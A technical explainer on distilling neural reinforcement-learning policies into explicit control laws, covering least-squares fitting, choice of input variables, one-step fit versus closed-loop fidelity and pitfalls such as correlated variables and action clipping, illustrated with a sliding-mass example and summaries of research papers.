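# Extracting a simple control law from a neural network policy and testing it in closed loop

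## Neural policies, control laws and the two tests of an extracted law

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a simulated car, a power grid or a video game. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes, and sometimes what it remembers, into its next action. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, whose many numerical weights don't directly show how the action depends on the observation. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) write in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* that large neural policies for grid operation take a lot of computation to evaluate, are hard to deploy on limited hardware and are opaque to operators.

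A control law is an explicit formula that computes the action from stated variables. Some trained networks behave so regularly that a short control law nearly reproduces their actions. To extract one, a researcher fits a formula to the actions of the trained network (the teacher) and then lets the formula (the student, or extracted law) control the system in the network's place.

### A mass on a line

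Consider a unit mass that slides without friction along a line. It has a position p and a velocity v, and the goal is to bring it to rest at p = 0. At each time step a network chooses an action u, which is an acceleration, and the environment responds as follows:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

The action changes the state, and the network computes its next action from the changed state. This feedback makes the system a closed loop. One run of the loop from a given starting state is called a rollout.

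Suppose that the network behaves approximately as

u = −kp − dv

This control law is linear because it multiplies each variable by a fixed coefficient, called a gain, and adds the results. The term with the restoring gain k acts like a spring, pushing the mass back towards the target harder the further away it is. The term with the damping gain d pushes against the mass's motion.

The mass settles at the target only with both terms. With k alone, it reaches the target at speed and overshoots. In the step-by-step version above, the swings then grow by a factor of √(1 + k) per step. At k = 0.2 that is almost 10% a step, or about 95-fold over 50 steps. With damping, the factor becomes √(1 + k − d) as long as the mass still oscillates, so the swings die away only if d is larger than k. At k = 0.2 and d = 0.5, they shrink by about 16% a step. Too much damping also makes the mass unstable, because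 each correction then reverses the motion and amplifies it. For k = 0.2, the limit is d = 2.1.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on this task. It had 100 units and received only the position of the mass. Early in training it pushed against position alone, and the mass swung ever more widely. To do better it had to infer the velocity from earlier positions. At intervals during training, Ger and Barak recorded positions, velocities and actions, and fitted a law of the form above. They describe the resulting gains as "only an approximation", since the network was nonlinear. The gains were still informative, because a long plateau in training ended when they moved from unstable values to stable ones.

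A law's interface is the set of variables it may use. In this example the interface contains p and v, although the network received only p. An interface can also be much smaller than the network's input. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted short driving programs from a network that controlled a simulated racing car using 29 sensors. Their acceleration program uses two of them. The car's position on the track determines which of two nearly identical formulas applies, and each formula computes the acceleration from engine speed alone.

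### The procedure in outline

For the mass, the work runs in this order:

1. Record the network in control. The researcher lets the network move the mass from many starting states and stores p, v and u at every step. These records are on-policy data, because the network's own actions led to every state in them.
2. Choose the variables. Position and velocity are the obvious candidates here. In a system with dozens of sensors the choice takes more work, and a variable left out at this stage cannot appear in the law.
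3. Fit the law. Least-squares regression finds the k and d that make the squared differences between the law's actions and the network's as small as possible.
4. Score the one-step fit, preferably on rollouts that played no part in the fitting.
5. Put the law in control. The researcher disconnects the network, and the law's output becomes the acceleration of the mass.
6. Compare rollouts under the law with rollouts under the network, from the same starting states and with the same disturbances.
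7. Explain any difference. The law may lack a variable, the true relation may be curved, or the recordings may cover too few situations. The answer usually sends the researcher back to an earlier step.

### One-step fit and closed-loop fidelity

One-step fit is how well the law predicts the network's action at single recorded moments. For a continuous action such as u, the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the network's actions for which the law accounts:

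R² = 1 − Σ(u − û)² / Σ(u − ū)²

Here u is the network's action at a recorded moment, û is the law's action at that moment, and ū is the average of the network's actions. A perfect law scores 1, a law that always outputs the average action scores 0, and a law that does worse than that scores below 0. When the agent picks from a short list of actions, researchers instead count how often the law's action matches the network's. For example, *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) defines the task as finding the symbolic policy that gives the network's action on the largest percentage of inputs.

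Closed-loop fidelity is how closely rollouts under the law match rollouts under the network. It has no single standard formula. For the mass, one could average the gap between the two position curves, or compare how long each takes to settle. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) start the network and the student from the same set of states, estimate from rollouts the reward each collects from each start, and take the normalised root-mean-square difference. They chose this measure because it reflects the actions each controller takes once the system responds. The measure is coarse because two controllers can collect equal rewards through different movements.

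One-step fit evaluates the law on states produced by running the network, while closed-loop fidelity evaluates it on states produced by running the law itself. In closed loop, each error affects the next state, so small errors can compound.

A law can score well on the one-step test and still fail in closed loop, as an example with the mass shows. Suppose the network behaves as k = 0.20 and d = 0.21, and the fit returns the right k but a slightly low damping gain of 0.19. The law scores an R² of about 0.998 on long recordings of the network. In closed loop, the network's swings shrink to a little over a third of their initial size in 200 steps, while the law's grow to about 2.7 times theirs, because its damping gain is below the threshold d = k. The one-step test misses this failure because every recorded state comes from a motion that the network had already damped. The example uses values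 chosen to be close to the threshold; with d = 0.5, an error of the same size would have little effect.

Ger and Barak observed something similar during training. They trained a second recurrent network to copy the outputs of an already trained one on random inputs, and tested it on the moving mass as it learned. Its copying error fell, but partway through training its control performance became sharply worse before recovering. Copying improved only slightly further during the recovery. The task was the same, but the student was another network rather than a linear law.

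A law in control can also reach states that are missing from the recordings. The difference between the states the network visits and those the law visits is called distribution shift. Verma and colleagues give the example of a candidate steering program that drives into a wall. The network never did this, so no recording of it shows the right action there. They therefore ran each candidate program on the track, computed the network's action for every observation the program met, and added those pairs to the data. Without this step, in the twelve hours allowed, the search found no program that could complete a lap.

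The two kinds of score do not always improve together. In the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Dahlin and colleagues trained decision trees of increasing depth to imitate a network. A decision tree picks an action by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. For ordinary trees, agreement with the network over a grid of states rose steadily with depth, but the rollout-based error also rose slightly. The effect is small and the students are trees, but anyone choosing a student by agreement alone would have taken the deepest tree without learning that the rollout-based error had risen.

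Closed-loop fidelity is also a stricter requirement than success at the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree extracted from a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each. But the network had held the pole almost vertical, while the tree made it rock between two angles and applied a chattering force, because a tree can output only a limited number of force levels. This difference would not matter for some purposes, but it does matter for a claim that the tree does what the network does.

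A law has behavioural sufficiency if it alone reproduces the network's behaviour within a stated tolerance and over a stated range of conditions. The claim of sufficiency applies only to that tolerance and range. Neither test determines whether the network calculates its actions in the same way as the law.

### What an extracted law is for

The first use is to state what an agent does in a form that others can check. The law "u = −0.2p − 0.5v, for positions p and velocities v between −2 and 2" gives a definite action for every state in that range, which anyone with access to the network can compare with the network's output, whereas "the network steers the mass to the target" is hard to refute. A simple law also makes formal proof practical. Verma and colleagues proved that one of their programs keeps its acceleration command between about −55 and 53 for any reasonable sensor readings, and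 judged their network too large for the verification tools of the time. They concede that these bounds had little value, because the simulator clips commands to a fixed range anyway.

A law also helps identify which signals an agent relies on. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fitted a linear policy to a trading agent whose inputs included times, prices and volumes. Its weights suggested a simple rule: buy when the volume of bids at the best price exceeds the volume of offers, and sell short when the reverse is true. The usual importance scores for the original agent were spread over most of its inputs. That agent used boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, but the method is the same for both. A large gain does not prove that a variable dominates, because gains depend on units and a variable that barely changes contributes little to the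 action even if its gain is large. For example, one of the formulas that *ReShap* (2026) prints for a simulated lunar lander multiplies vertical velocity by 37.1 and no other variable by more than 6.66, which suggests but does not establish that vertical velocity dominates.

Finally, the law may be small enough to analyse, and perhaps to use instead of the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that played a simplified game of Pong. The tree played perfectly in ordinary trials, but an automatic checker found, in under five seconds, a starting position from which the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the fault was in the tree. The researchers repaired the tree and proved that the repaired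 version never loses, though the proof does not cover the network.

### From policy distillation to readable laws

The practice grew out of model compression, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) brought it to reinforcement learning. The teachers were networks that played Atari games and generated all the training data. Students with 15 times fewer parameters played about as well as the teachers. The choice of fitting error mattered a great deal. In Breakout, a student that minimised squared error on the teacher's action values reached 34% of the teacher's score, while one that matched the teacher's relative preferences among actions reached 95%. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) showed that researchers were using many versions of the method and that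 subtle variations could change what the student in effect optimises. The term now covers both offline distillation, from a finished teacher, and online distillation, in which teacher and student learn together, as *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) explains. Extracting a control law is normally offline distillation, but the early work differed from it in that the students were also neural networks and the aim was efficiency.

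Readable students became prominent in 2018, with the driving programs of Verma and colleagues and the decision trees of Bastani and colleagues. Trees are easy for a machine to verify but not always easy for a person to follow. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for full Atari Pong had 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can work through a deep tree by hand. Linear students are shorter. Dispoto and colleagues extracted linear policies from networks for two classic control tasks, with the continuous action divided into 50 or 100 options, and judged them by the reward they earned in control. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) divide the state space into regions and give each its own linear law. They report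 that the result matches or slightly outperforms the original network. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) extends the approach by weighting each error by its estimated effect on performance. Most of this work judges students by their performance. *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that earlier research had studied at length whether students keep the teacher's performance, but had given much less attention to whether they stay faithful to the teacher's policy.

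## Choosing the variables the law may read

The variables an extracted law may read limit what it can express, however much data the researcher collects. Researchers can choose from five kinds of variables or combine them.

| Interface | Example for the mass | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | The current position reading | Leaves out whatever the network remembers |
| Physical state | Position and velocity | The network may act on an estimate that differs from the true state |
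| Error, its integral and its derivative | Distance to the target, its running sum and its latest change | Assumes a task with a target value |
| Window of past observations and actions | The last few positions and accelerations | Many gains, which mean little one by one |
| Quantities decoded from the hidden state | A velocity estimate computed from the network's memory | The decoder becomes part of the law and needs checks of its own |

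A network without memory computes its action from the current observation alone, so the raw observation is always enough to predict that action. But raw observations can be hard for a person to interpret, because a gain on one pixel of a camera image means very little. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) therefore used versions of Atari games that describe the objects on the screen instead of supplying its pixels. For Breakout, that description still has 452 numbers.

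### The limit an interface sets

Write z for the variables in the interface and a for the network's action. Among all recorded moments with the same z, the network may have taken different actions, because it also used something that z leaves out. A law that reads only z gives the same output at all of these moments. Its best choice is their average, E[a|z], and the spread around that average remains as error. For any law f, the mean squared error is therefore

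E[(a − f(z))²] = E[Var(a|z)] + E[(E[a|z] − f(z))²]

The two parts add without a cross term because the deviations of a from E[a|z] average to zero at every value of z. The first part, E[Var(a|z)], does not depend on f, so no law that reads only z can have a mean squared error below it.

For a linear law Lz, where z includes a constant 1 to allow an offset, the second part becomes E[(E[a|z] − Lz)²]. With the best possible gains, any error left in this part is there because the average action given z is a nonlinear function of z.

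Suppose a network controls the mass with u = −0.2p − 0.5v, and the recorded positions and velocities are independent and have equal variance. A law that reads only position can then reach an R² of at most 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.14, however complicated its formula. Now suppose the action depends only on the distance from the target, |p|, and the recorded positions lie symmetrically around the target. Position determines the action completely, so none of the error comes from missing variables, yet the best linear law in p is a constant, with an R² of 0. Adding |p| to the variables the law may read fixes this and requires no new measurement.

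Many networks output a probability distribution from which the agent samples its action. The sampling noise then adds to E[Var(a|z)] for every interface, so it is better to record the distribution's mean than the sampled action.

Both parts are averages over the recorded states, so an interface can have a limit near zero on the recordings and a much higher one in situations the network rarely encountered.

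### Error, integral and derivative

Many industrial controllers read three quantities computed from the error e, the difference between the target value and the measured one. With a time step Δ, they are

- the error itself, e(t)
- its running integral, I(t) = I(t−1) + Δ·e(t)
- its derivative, D(t) = (e(t) − e(t−1)) / Δ

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller multiplies each by a gain and adds the results:

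u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·I(t) + Kd·D(t)

For the mass with its target at 0, the error is −p, so Kp is the restoring gain k and Kd is the damping gain d. The integral is needed when a steady force pushes on the system. If a constant push accelerates the mass by 0.1 per step and k = 0.2, a law without an integral leaves the mass at rest 0.5 away from the target, where the restoring force balances the push. The integral grows while any error remains, until it cancels the push.

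Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, point out that a PID controller is a small recurrent network. Its memory holds the running integral and the last error, and its three output weights are the gains. They also prove that a recurrent network whose hidden units have bounded values, such as an LSTM, cannot reproduce the integral term over unlimited time, because the integral of a constant error grows without bound. Such a network can learn the integral over the length of its training runs, so an integral gain fitted to it may describe it well over that length but fail on longer runs.

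In the same work, Félix-Arredondo and colleagues compared the best PID law for a simulated nonlinear system with the best possible action in every state, to measure what a PID interface leaves out. They counted only the next step's cost. The calculation has the same form as the error split above, except that the target is the optimal action instead of a trained network's. No controller could lower the best PID law's cost by more than 5.88%. When the law could also add a constant to its output, that limit fell to 4.00%, so about a third of the shortfall came from the missing constant.

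### Memory as a window of past readings

A law that cannot read velocity can often read two positions instead. Take k = 1, d = 0.2 and a time step of 0.1. Replacing velocity by the position difference (p(t) − p(t−1)) / 0.1 gives

u(t) = −p(t) − 0.2 × (p(t) − p(t−1)) / 0.1 = −3p(t) + 2p(t−1)

Both formulas describe the same control, although their gains look quite different. Someone who read the second formula on its own might conclude that the network responds three times as strongly to position and that the previous reading moves the system away from the target. The original gains can be recovered from the two weights, which add up to −1, or −k. Multiplying the weight on the earlier position by the time step gives 0.2, which is d.

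The match is exact if the velocity reading is itself a position difference. In a simulation that updates position from the current velocity, as the one for the mass does, the difference gives the velocity one step earlier. The missing change in velocity is 0.1 times the last action, so the exact law is

u(t) = −3p(t) + 2p(t−1) − 0.02u(t−1)

The extra term hardly matters here, since the swings shrink by about 0.5% a step with or without it. But it shows why a window often has to include past actions as well as past observations.

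The same idea works for a much larger class of controllers. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action. The optimal controller has two components. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state, which it predicts from a model and corrects with each new sensor reading y. A linear law then computes the action from the estimate:

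x̂(t+1) = M·x̂(t) + F·u(t) + G·y(t+1)

u(t) = H·x̂(t)

The estimate depends on the whole history, so one might expect that no fixed formula on a short window could replace it. Guo, Al Makdah and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control*, build on an earlier result that one can. If the state has n entries, the window needs the last n actions and the last n readings, including the current one. The argument runs as follows:

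1. Treat the estimate at the start of the window as unknown. It has n entries.
2. Each action in the window is H times the estimate at that moment. That estimate is a known linear function of the starting estimate and of the readings and actions since then.
3. The n recorded actions therefore give enough equations to solve for the starting estimate, for almost all choices of system.
4. Run the filter forward to the present and multiply the result by H.

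Every step is linear, so the calculation reduces to one fixed gain for each number in the window. For the mass, which has two state variables and one sensor, the law has four gains.

In this setting, the window is a better input for the law than the true physical state. The controller acts on its estimate of the state, so its action can differ between two moments with the same true position and velocity if the estimates differ. A law that reads the true state therefore has some error that reading the window avoids.

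Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the window form "lacks interpretability". They recover some structure by splitting the gains into a product of two matrices. The first condenses the window into a smaller set of numbers, and the second turns these numbers into actions. Only the second depends on the cost function. A researcher could therefore in principle reuse the first matrix for networks trained on the same system with different objectives, although Guo and colleagues worked with exactly optimal linear controllers rather than networks.

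The gains on the window are unique with one actuator but not with several, because past actions computed from the same estimate carry overlapping information. In a system with four state variables, two actuators and one sensor, the window holds 12 numbers, but these vary in only eight independent directions. Infinitely many sets of gains then give identical actions on the recordings, so the size of any single gain is not meaningful.

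Past actions are also risky inputs, because if the network's actions change slowly, a law that repeats the previous action can score a high R² without controlling anything.

### Two variables for a network with 100 units

Ger and Barak explain why gains on position and velocity alone could describe their recurrent network, and when during training these two variables stop being enough.

Training can be divided into three stages. In Stage 1, the network pushes against position alone. Stage 2 is the plateau that follows. In Stage 3, the network refines its control until the mass moves to the target quickly and without oscillating.

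Ger and Barak fitted the two gains by regression and also derived them from the equations of a simplified network with linear units and a simple pattern of recurrent weights. With this network, the mass and the 100 units behave exactly like a system of four variables: position, velocity and two weighted sums of the units' activity. The motion of such a system is a combination of modes, patterns that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per step. During Stages 1 and 2, two modes that together form one swing dominate, and the others die out almost at once. While only the swing is left, position and velocity determine the two weighted sums, so the action is an exact linear function of position and velocity. The swing supplies two equations for the two gains of this function. In Stage 2, the gains from these equations agreed closely with those from regression.

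In Stage 3, two variables no longer determine the action exactly. A third mode fades slowly enough to influence it, so moments with the same position and velocity can have different actions. The two gains still remained a good approximation in practice, because the third mode stayed strongly correlated with the swing. Ger and Barak conclude that the two-gain description would fail if three or more slow modes appeared without such a correlation. The law would then need more variables.

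In a second task, Ger and Barak trained networks to follow a target that moved in two dimensions as a sum of sinusoids with four frequencies. The networks learned to track the frequencies one after another, starting with the slowest. The target's motion alone has eight state variables. Ger and Barak did not fit effective gains on this task, but a law for a late stage of training would presumably need a larger interface than a law for an early stage.

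### Quantities decoded from the hidden state

When the useful variables are inside the network's memory, a researcher can train a decoder, a function that estimates them from the hidden state. Decoding is useful when it yields a few quantities that have a meaning outside the network. In many recurrent networks, including Ger and Barak's, the action is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so a linear law that reads all of them has an R² of 1 but only copies the network's last layer, with one gain per unit.

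A law that reads quantities decoded from the network's memory cannot completely replace the network, because the network must keep running to update that memory. To make the law self-contained, the researcher has to compute those quantities another way, for example from a window of past readings.

The variables to decode are usually an estimate of the physical state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose instead the value gradient, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. In LQG control, the value gradient is P·x̂, a fixed matrix times the state estimate, so a linear law can use either one with a change of gains. In nonlinear tasks, the choice can matter. Leeftink and colleagues trained networks on a nonlinear stabilisation task for which they could compute the optimal value gradients.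 When they trained on reward alone, most hidden states contained no more information about the value gradient than could be decoded linearly from the physical state. When they added an objective that rewarded a match with the value gradient, nearly all hidden states contained more. The physical state is therefore the more natural starting point for a network trained on reward alone.

*Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2026) shows a difficulty with decoding physical quantities. The study examined a policy that can fly quadcopters of very different sizes and weights. One part of the system condenses recent sensor readings and actions into a latent, a list of eight numbers, which the policy uses to adapt its motor commands to the craft. Zhang and colleagues decoded the latent into 19 physical parameters, including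 mass, arm length, drag and the strength of each motor.

No decoder can recover all of these parameters uniquely, because different craft can move in the same way. A heavy quadcopter with strong motors can respond to its controller just like a lighter one with weaker motors. Vertical acceleration, for instance, depends on thrust divided by mass, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The system computes the latent from recent motion, which does not differ between such craft. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a decoder that produces a range of plausible parameter sets for each latent instead of a single estimate.

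They tested it by replaying recorded flights. At each moment, they inserted a decoded set of parameters into a standard quadcopter controller and compared its motor commands with those the policy had issued. On the fastest figure-eight flight, the controller's commands had a root-mean-square error of 0.032, on a scale where 1 is full motor speed, and a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's. A decoder that gave one best estimate had an error of 0.059 and a correlation of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging, since a single estimate is a mean over many different craft and may not describe any consistent one. The advantage was smaller but still clear when they attached a 100-gram weight off-centre during hover (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.61).

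The replay was open-loop, so the standard controller never flew the craft in this test. The training objective also included a term that reconstructed the physical parameters from a version of the latent, so part of the physical content was there by design. Separate simulations, in which the policy flew the decoded craft under disturbances, predicted sideways errors well but vertical errors less reliably. Decoding a quantity also doesn't establish that the policy uses it, which needs a separate test.

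An extracted law should read combinations of parameters that the motion determines, such as thrust divided by mass, rather than the individual parameters.

### When a reduced state has dynamics of its own

A small set of variables can be enough to predict the action at every moment but not what happens next. This matters when analysing the closed loop using only those variables, for example to work out whether the system will settle.

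Suppose that the full state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and that the reduced state is z = Sx. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, give the exact condition under which the next z depends only on the current z and the action. The states that S maps to zero form its kernel, and A must map every state in the kernel back into the kernel. Equivalently, there must be a matrix N such that

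SA = NS

The reduced state then follows z(t+1) = Nz(t) + SBu(t), so two full states with the same z must still have the same z one step later under the same action.

For the mass, position alone fails this condition. Two masses at the same position with different velocities will be at different positions after one step. Velocity alone meets it, because v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t) does not involve position. However, a law that reads only velocity can stop the mass but cannot bring it to the target.

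Lutkus and colleagues therefore add a second condition, detectability, which requires any motion that does not appear in z to die out on its own. Velocity alone fails this condition because an error in position does not die out. If both conditions hold and no variable in z is redundant, a linear law stabilises the reduced system exactly when it stabilises the full one. This result applies to linear systems. For nonlinear systems, it holds at most approximately, and only near an equilibrium.

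A reduced state can be highly predictable because it leaves out the part that is hard to control. Lutkus and colleagues' main example is a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections and 40 state variables, which has to balance upright. Only one of its bending motions is unstable. They learned two reduced descriptions from the same kind of data and designed a linear controller for each. The first description was trained to reconstruct the full state over many steps, and it retained the unstable motion. With its controller, the arm returned upright even when it started with sections bent by up to 122°. The second was trained only to predict its own future values, and it dropped the unstable motion. With that controller, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

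The same applies to the common practice of keeping the combinations of variables that vary most in the recordings. Lutkus and colleagues warn that this can discard an unstable motion that happened to be small during the observation period. This is likely in recordings of a successful network, because the network keeps unstable motions small.

### Selecting a small set

Candidate variables usually outnumber those that a readable law can hold. One way to reduce them is to penalise gains. After scaling all variables to the same spread, the researcher minimises

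mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute gains)

As the penalty weight λ increases, more gains become exactly zero, and their variables drop out of the law. The penalty also shrinks the remaining gains, including any damping gain that keeps the loop stable. It is therefore safer to use the penalty only to select the variables, then refit their gains without it.

Another way is to drop one variable at a time, refit the law and see how much the error rises. For a linear least-squares law, the rise on the fitting data equals the dropped variable's squared gain times the variance left after regressing that variable linearly on the others. The researcher removes the variable with the smallest rise and repeats the process until the error exceeds a tolerance set in advance. The rise measures only one-step fit, so the reduced law still has to pass a closed-loop test.

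Kohler and colleagues measure a policy's readability by first rewriting it as plain sequential code, without loops or array operations. The time the code takes to compute one action stands for the effort of working through a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the entire policy. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type received almost the same scores regardless of their number of parameters.

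They applied these measures to linear laws, decision trees and small networks, drawn from about 40,000 students extracted from larger networks. The ranking depended on the measure. Trees needed less time per action than networks, since each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for a simulated lunar lander and a tree for Pong.

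Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state variables predicted the time per action better than any other task property they compared. A linear law that scores every available action and picks the highest needs one gain per variable for each action. In the mountain-car task, with two variables and three actions, it has six gains and three constants. In the Atari game Seaquest, with 180 variables and 18 actions, it would have 3,240 gains, too many for anyone to follow by hand even though the law is linear. Kohler and colleagues did not test sparse laws, though they expect sparsity to affect the time considerably. They also used substitute measures for human judgement, and compared these with earlier user studies rather than testing people on the policies themselves.

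### Correlated variables

Selection becomes unreliable when variables move together. Suppose that the network controls the mass by u = −0.07p − 0.8v, with a time step of 1. After the first few steps, the mass approaches the target along a fixed path on which v is always −0.1 times p. If the recordings contain only this phase, velocity adds nothing to position, and dropping it does not increase the error at all. The position-only law that fits the recordings is

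u = +0.01p

The position-only law has an R² of 1, but its gain has the wrong sign. The network pushes the mass towards the target and brakes at the same time, and on this path the braking is slightly stronger, so the net push points away from the target. Under the position-only law, any deviation from the path grows by 10% a step. Dropping position instead gives u = −0.1v, which fits equally well but does not depend on where the target is. The correct law and infinitely many others in between also fit the recordings equally well.

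When position and velocity are correlated, the law still predicts the correct action on the recorded path, but its individual gains no longer show how the network would respond if position changed and velocity did not. Correlation also affects both selection methods. If two variables are nearly identical, the penalty may keep either one more or less by chance. Dropping one variable at a time makes both look unnecessary, although the law needs one of them.

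Windows of past readings have this problem because consecutive readings are nearly equal. If the time step in the two-position example shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the law becomes u = −21p(t) + 20p(t−1). An error of 1% in the second weight now changes the restoring gain by 20%. A law that instead reads position and its rate of change gives the same control with gains of 1 and 0.2, and it is much less sensitive to such errors.

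The best remedy is data in which the variables move separately, from varied starting states or from small random pushes during the run. If the network has no memory and takes the variables as inputs, a more direct check is to change one input, hold the others fixed and record how the action changes. A model can predict a quantity accurately without accurately estimating how it responds to the control action. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, Kong and Fresca (2026) trained models of fluid flows to predict the quantity that a controller should reduce. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.9996 with the full simulation, but its estimates of how that quantity would change with the control action had a correlation of only 0.459.

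## Fitting the law to the network's actions

Once the researcher has chosen the variables, fitting a linear law takes one calculation. Suppose the recordings contain N moments. Each row of a matrix Z holds the variables at one moment, plus a 1 for the offset, and a vector a holds the network's actions. Least squares chooses the gains g that minimise ‖a − Zg‖², which gives

g = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀa

The inverse exists only if no variable is an exact linear combination of the others in the recordings. If one comes close, small changes in the data produce large changes in the gains. Ridge regression steadies them by adding λ times the sum of the squared gains to the error:

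g = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀa

The ridge penalty usually leaves out the offset. It shrinks the gains without setting any of them to zero, unlike the penalty on the gains' absolute values used to select variables.

The effect of a ridge penalty depends on units, because a position in millimetres needs a gain a thousand times smaller than the same position in metres. The researcher therefore standardises each variable before fitting, by subtracting its mean mᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation sᵢ. A gain hᵢ on the standardised variable becomes hᵢ/sᵢ on the original one, and the offset decreases by the sum of hᵢmᵢ/sᵢ over all variables. The standardised gains are also worth reporting, because each gives the change in action when its variable changes by a typical amount, sᵢ.

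### Which action to record

If the network samples its actions, the regression target is the mean of its action distribution. The sampled actions should still drive the system during recording, because their randomness moves the state in directions that help determine the gains. If the law takes past actions as inputs, these must be the sampled ones, because the system responded to them.

Limits on the action distort the fit. Suppose the network computes −2p, the actuator clips this to the range −1 to 1, and the recorded positions p follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A least-squares fit to the clipped actions gives a gain of −0.77, although the gain within the limits is −2, because the fit averages the steep middle section with the two flat ends. The R² is still 0.79.

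The simplest remedy is to fit the law to the network's output before the limit is applied, then apply the same limit to the law when it is in control. However, outputs far beyond the limit can dominate the squared error, even though their exact size has no effect on the system. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) used a compromise when fitting polynomial laws to networks. It cut the training targets off at −5 and 5, and applied the tighter physical limits only during rollouts. The paper found that looser limits sometimes allowed a smoother law, while removing them altogether risked a needlessly complicated one.

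When only the limited actions are available, the researcher can include the limit in the law and minimise the error numerically:

Σ(a − clip(Zg))²

If the fit clips the law's command to the action limits before comparing it with the network's action, a sample at a limit adds no error as long as the law's unclipped command is at or beyond that limit. Deleting the samples at the limits is easier, and works if the law is nearly exact within the limits. Otherwise, deletion biases the gains because it removes samples where something outside the law made the action unusually large.

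### Scoring the fit

Consecutive moments in a rollout are nearly identical. If the researcher assigns moments at random to a fitting set and a test set, nearly every test moment has a close neighbour in the fitting set, so a law with too many terms can score well by memorising. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set. Episodes that start from the same state and run without disturbances should go into the same set. The penalty λ should be chosen on its own held-out episodes, separate from those used for the final score.

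The score also needs comparison with predictors that involve no understanding of the task. One of them repeats the network's last action. If consecutive actions have a correlation of ρ, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, so repetition has an R² of

R² = 2ρ − 1

With ρ = 0.99, that is 0.98. A law with an R² of 0.97 is then worse than repetition, even though 0.97 looks excellent on its own. A score relative to repetition makes this visible:

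S = 1 − Σ(u(t) − û(t))² / Σ(u(t) − u(t−1))²

Here û(t) is the law's action. The law with an R² of 0.97 scores S = −0.5, and one with 0.998 scores S = 0.9.

Another useful baseline predicts the network's average action at each time since the start of the episode, without using the state. It can do very well when all episodes begin alike. If there are only a few possible actions, the baseline instead predicts the network's most frequent action at each time.

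### Gains that feedback leaves undetermined

A law can beat all these baselines on held-out episodes and still have the wrong gains, as the example with correlated variables showed. In continuous time, one can work out exactly what such recordings leave open. Let the mass move with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and suppose the network acts exactly as

u = −2p − 3v

The position then follows

p(t) = A·e^(−t) + B·e^(−2t)

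where the starting state determines A and B. The second term fades sooner, and the mass settles along the line v = −p. On that line the network's action is −2p + 3p, or +p.

The law u = +p therefore fits the settled part of the recording with an R² of 1. In closed loop, it produces one mode that shrinks as e^(−t) and another that grows as e^t. A mass that starts exactly on the line follows the same path as it would under the network, but a displacement of 0.001 from that path grows to a full unit after about 7.6 units of time.

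Every law of the form

u = −kp − (k + 1)v

gives +p on the line, so all of them fit equally well. In control, their two modes are e^(−t) and e^(−kt). The recordings determine the first mode and contain no information about the second. The network has k = 2, and the law u = +p has k = −1.

Penalties on the gains do not solve this. A small ridge penalty selects the law with the smallest sum of squared gains, which is k = −0.5:

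u = 0.5p − 0.5v

The fitted law has a mode that grows as e^(0.5t). A penalty on absolute gains does no better, because it is the same for all values of k from −1 to 0, and none of these laws returns the mass to the target after a disturbance. The penalty favors small gains, but the loop is stable only if k is above zero.

The regression needs moments away from the line. With q = p + v, which measures the distance from it, the network's law becomes

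u = p − 3q

A mass that starts at rest at p = 1 has q = e^(−2t), so its first moments supply the missing information. If the fit has residual errors of size σ that are independent from moment to moment, the standard error of the coefficient on q is about

σ / (√N · s)

where s is the standard deviation of the part of q that p does not predict. Adding settled moments to the recording hardly helps, since s shrinks as N grows. Many short episodes from varied starts are worth more than a long one.

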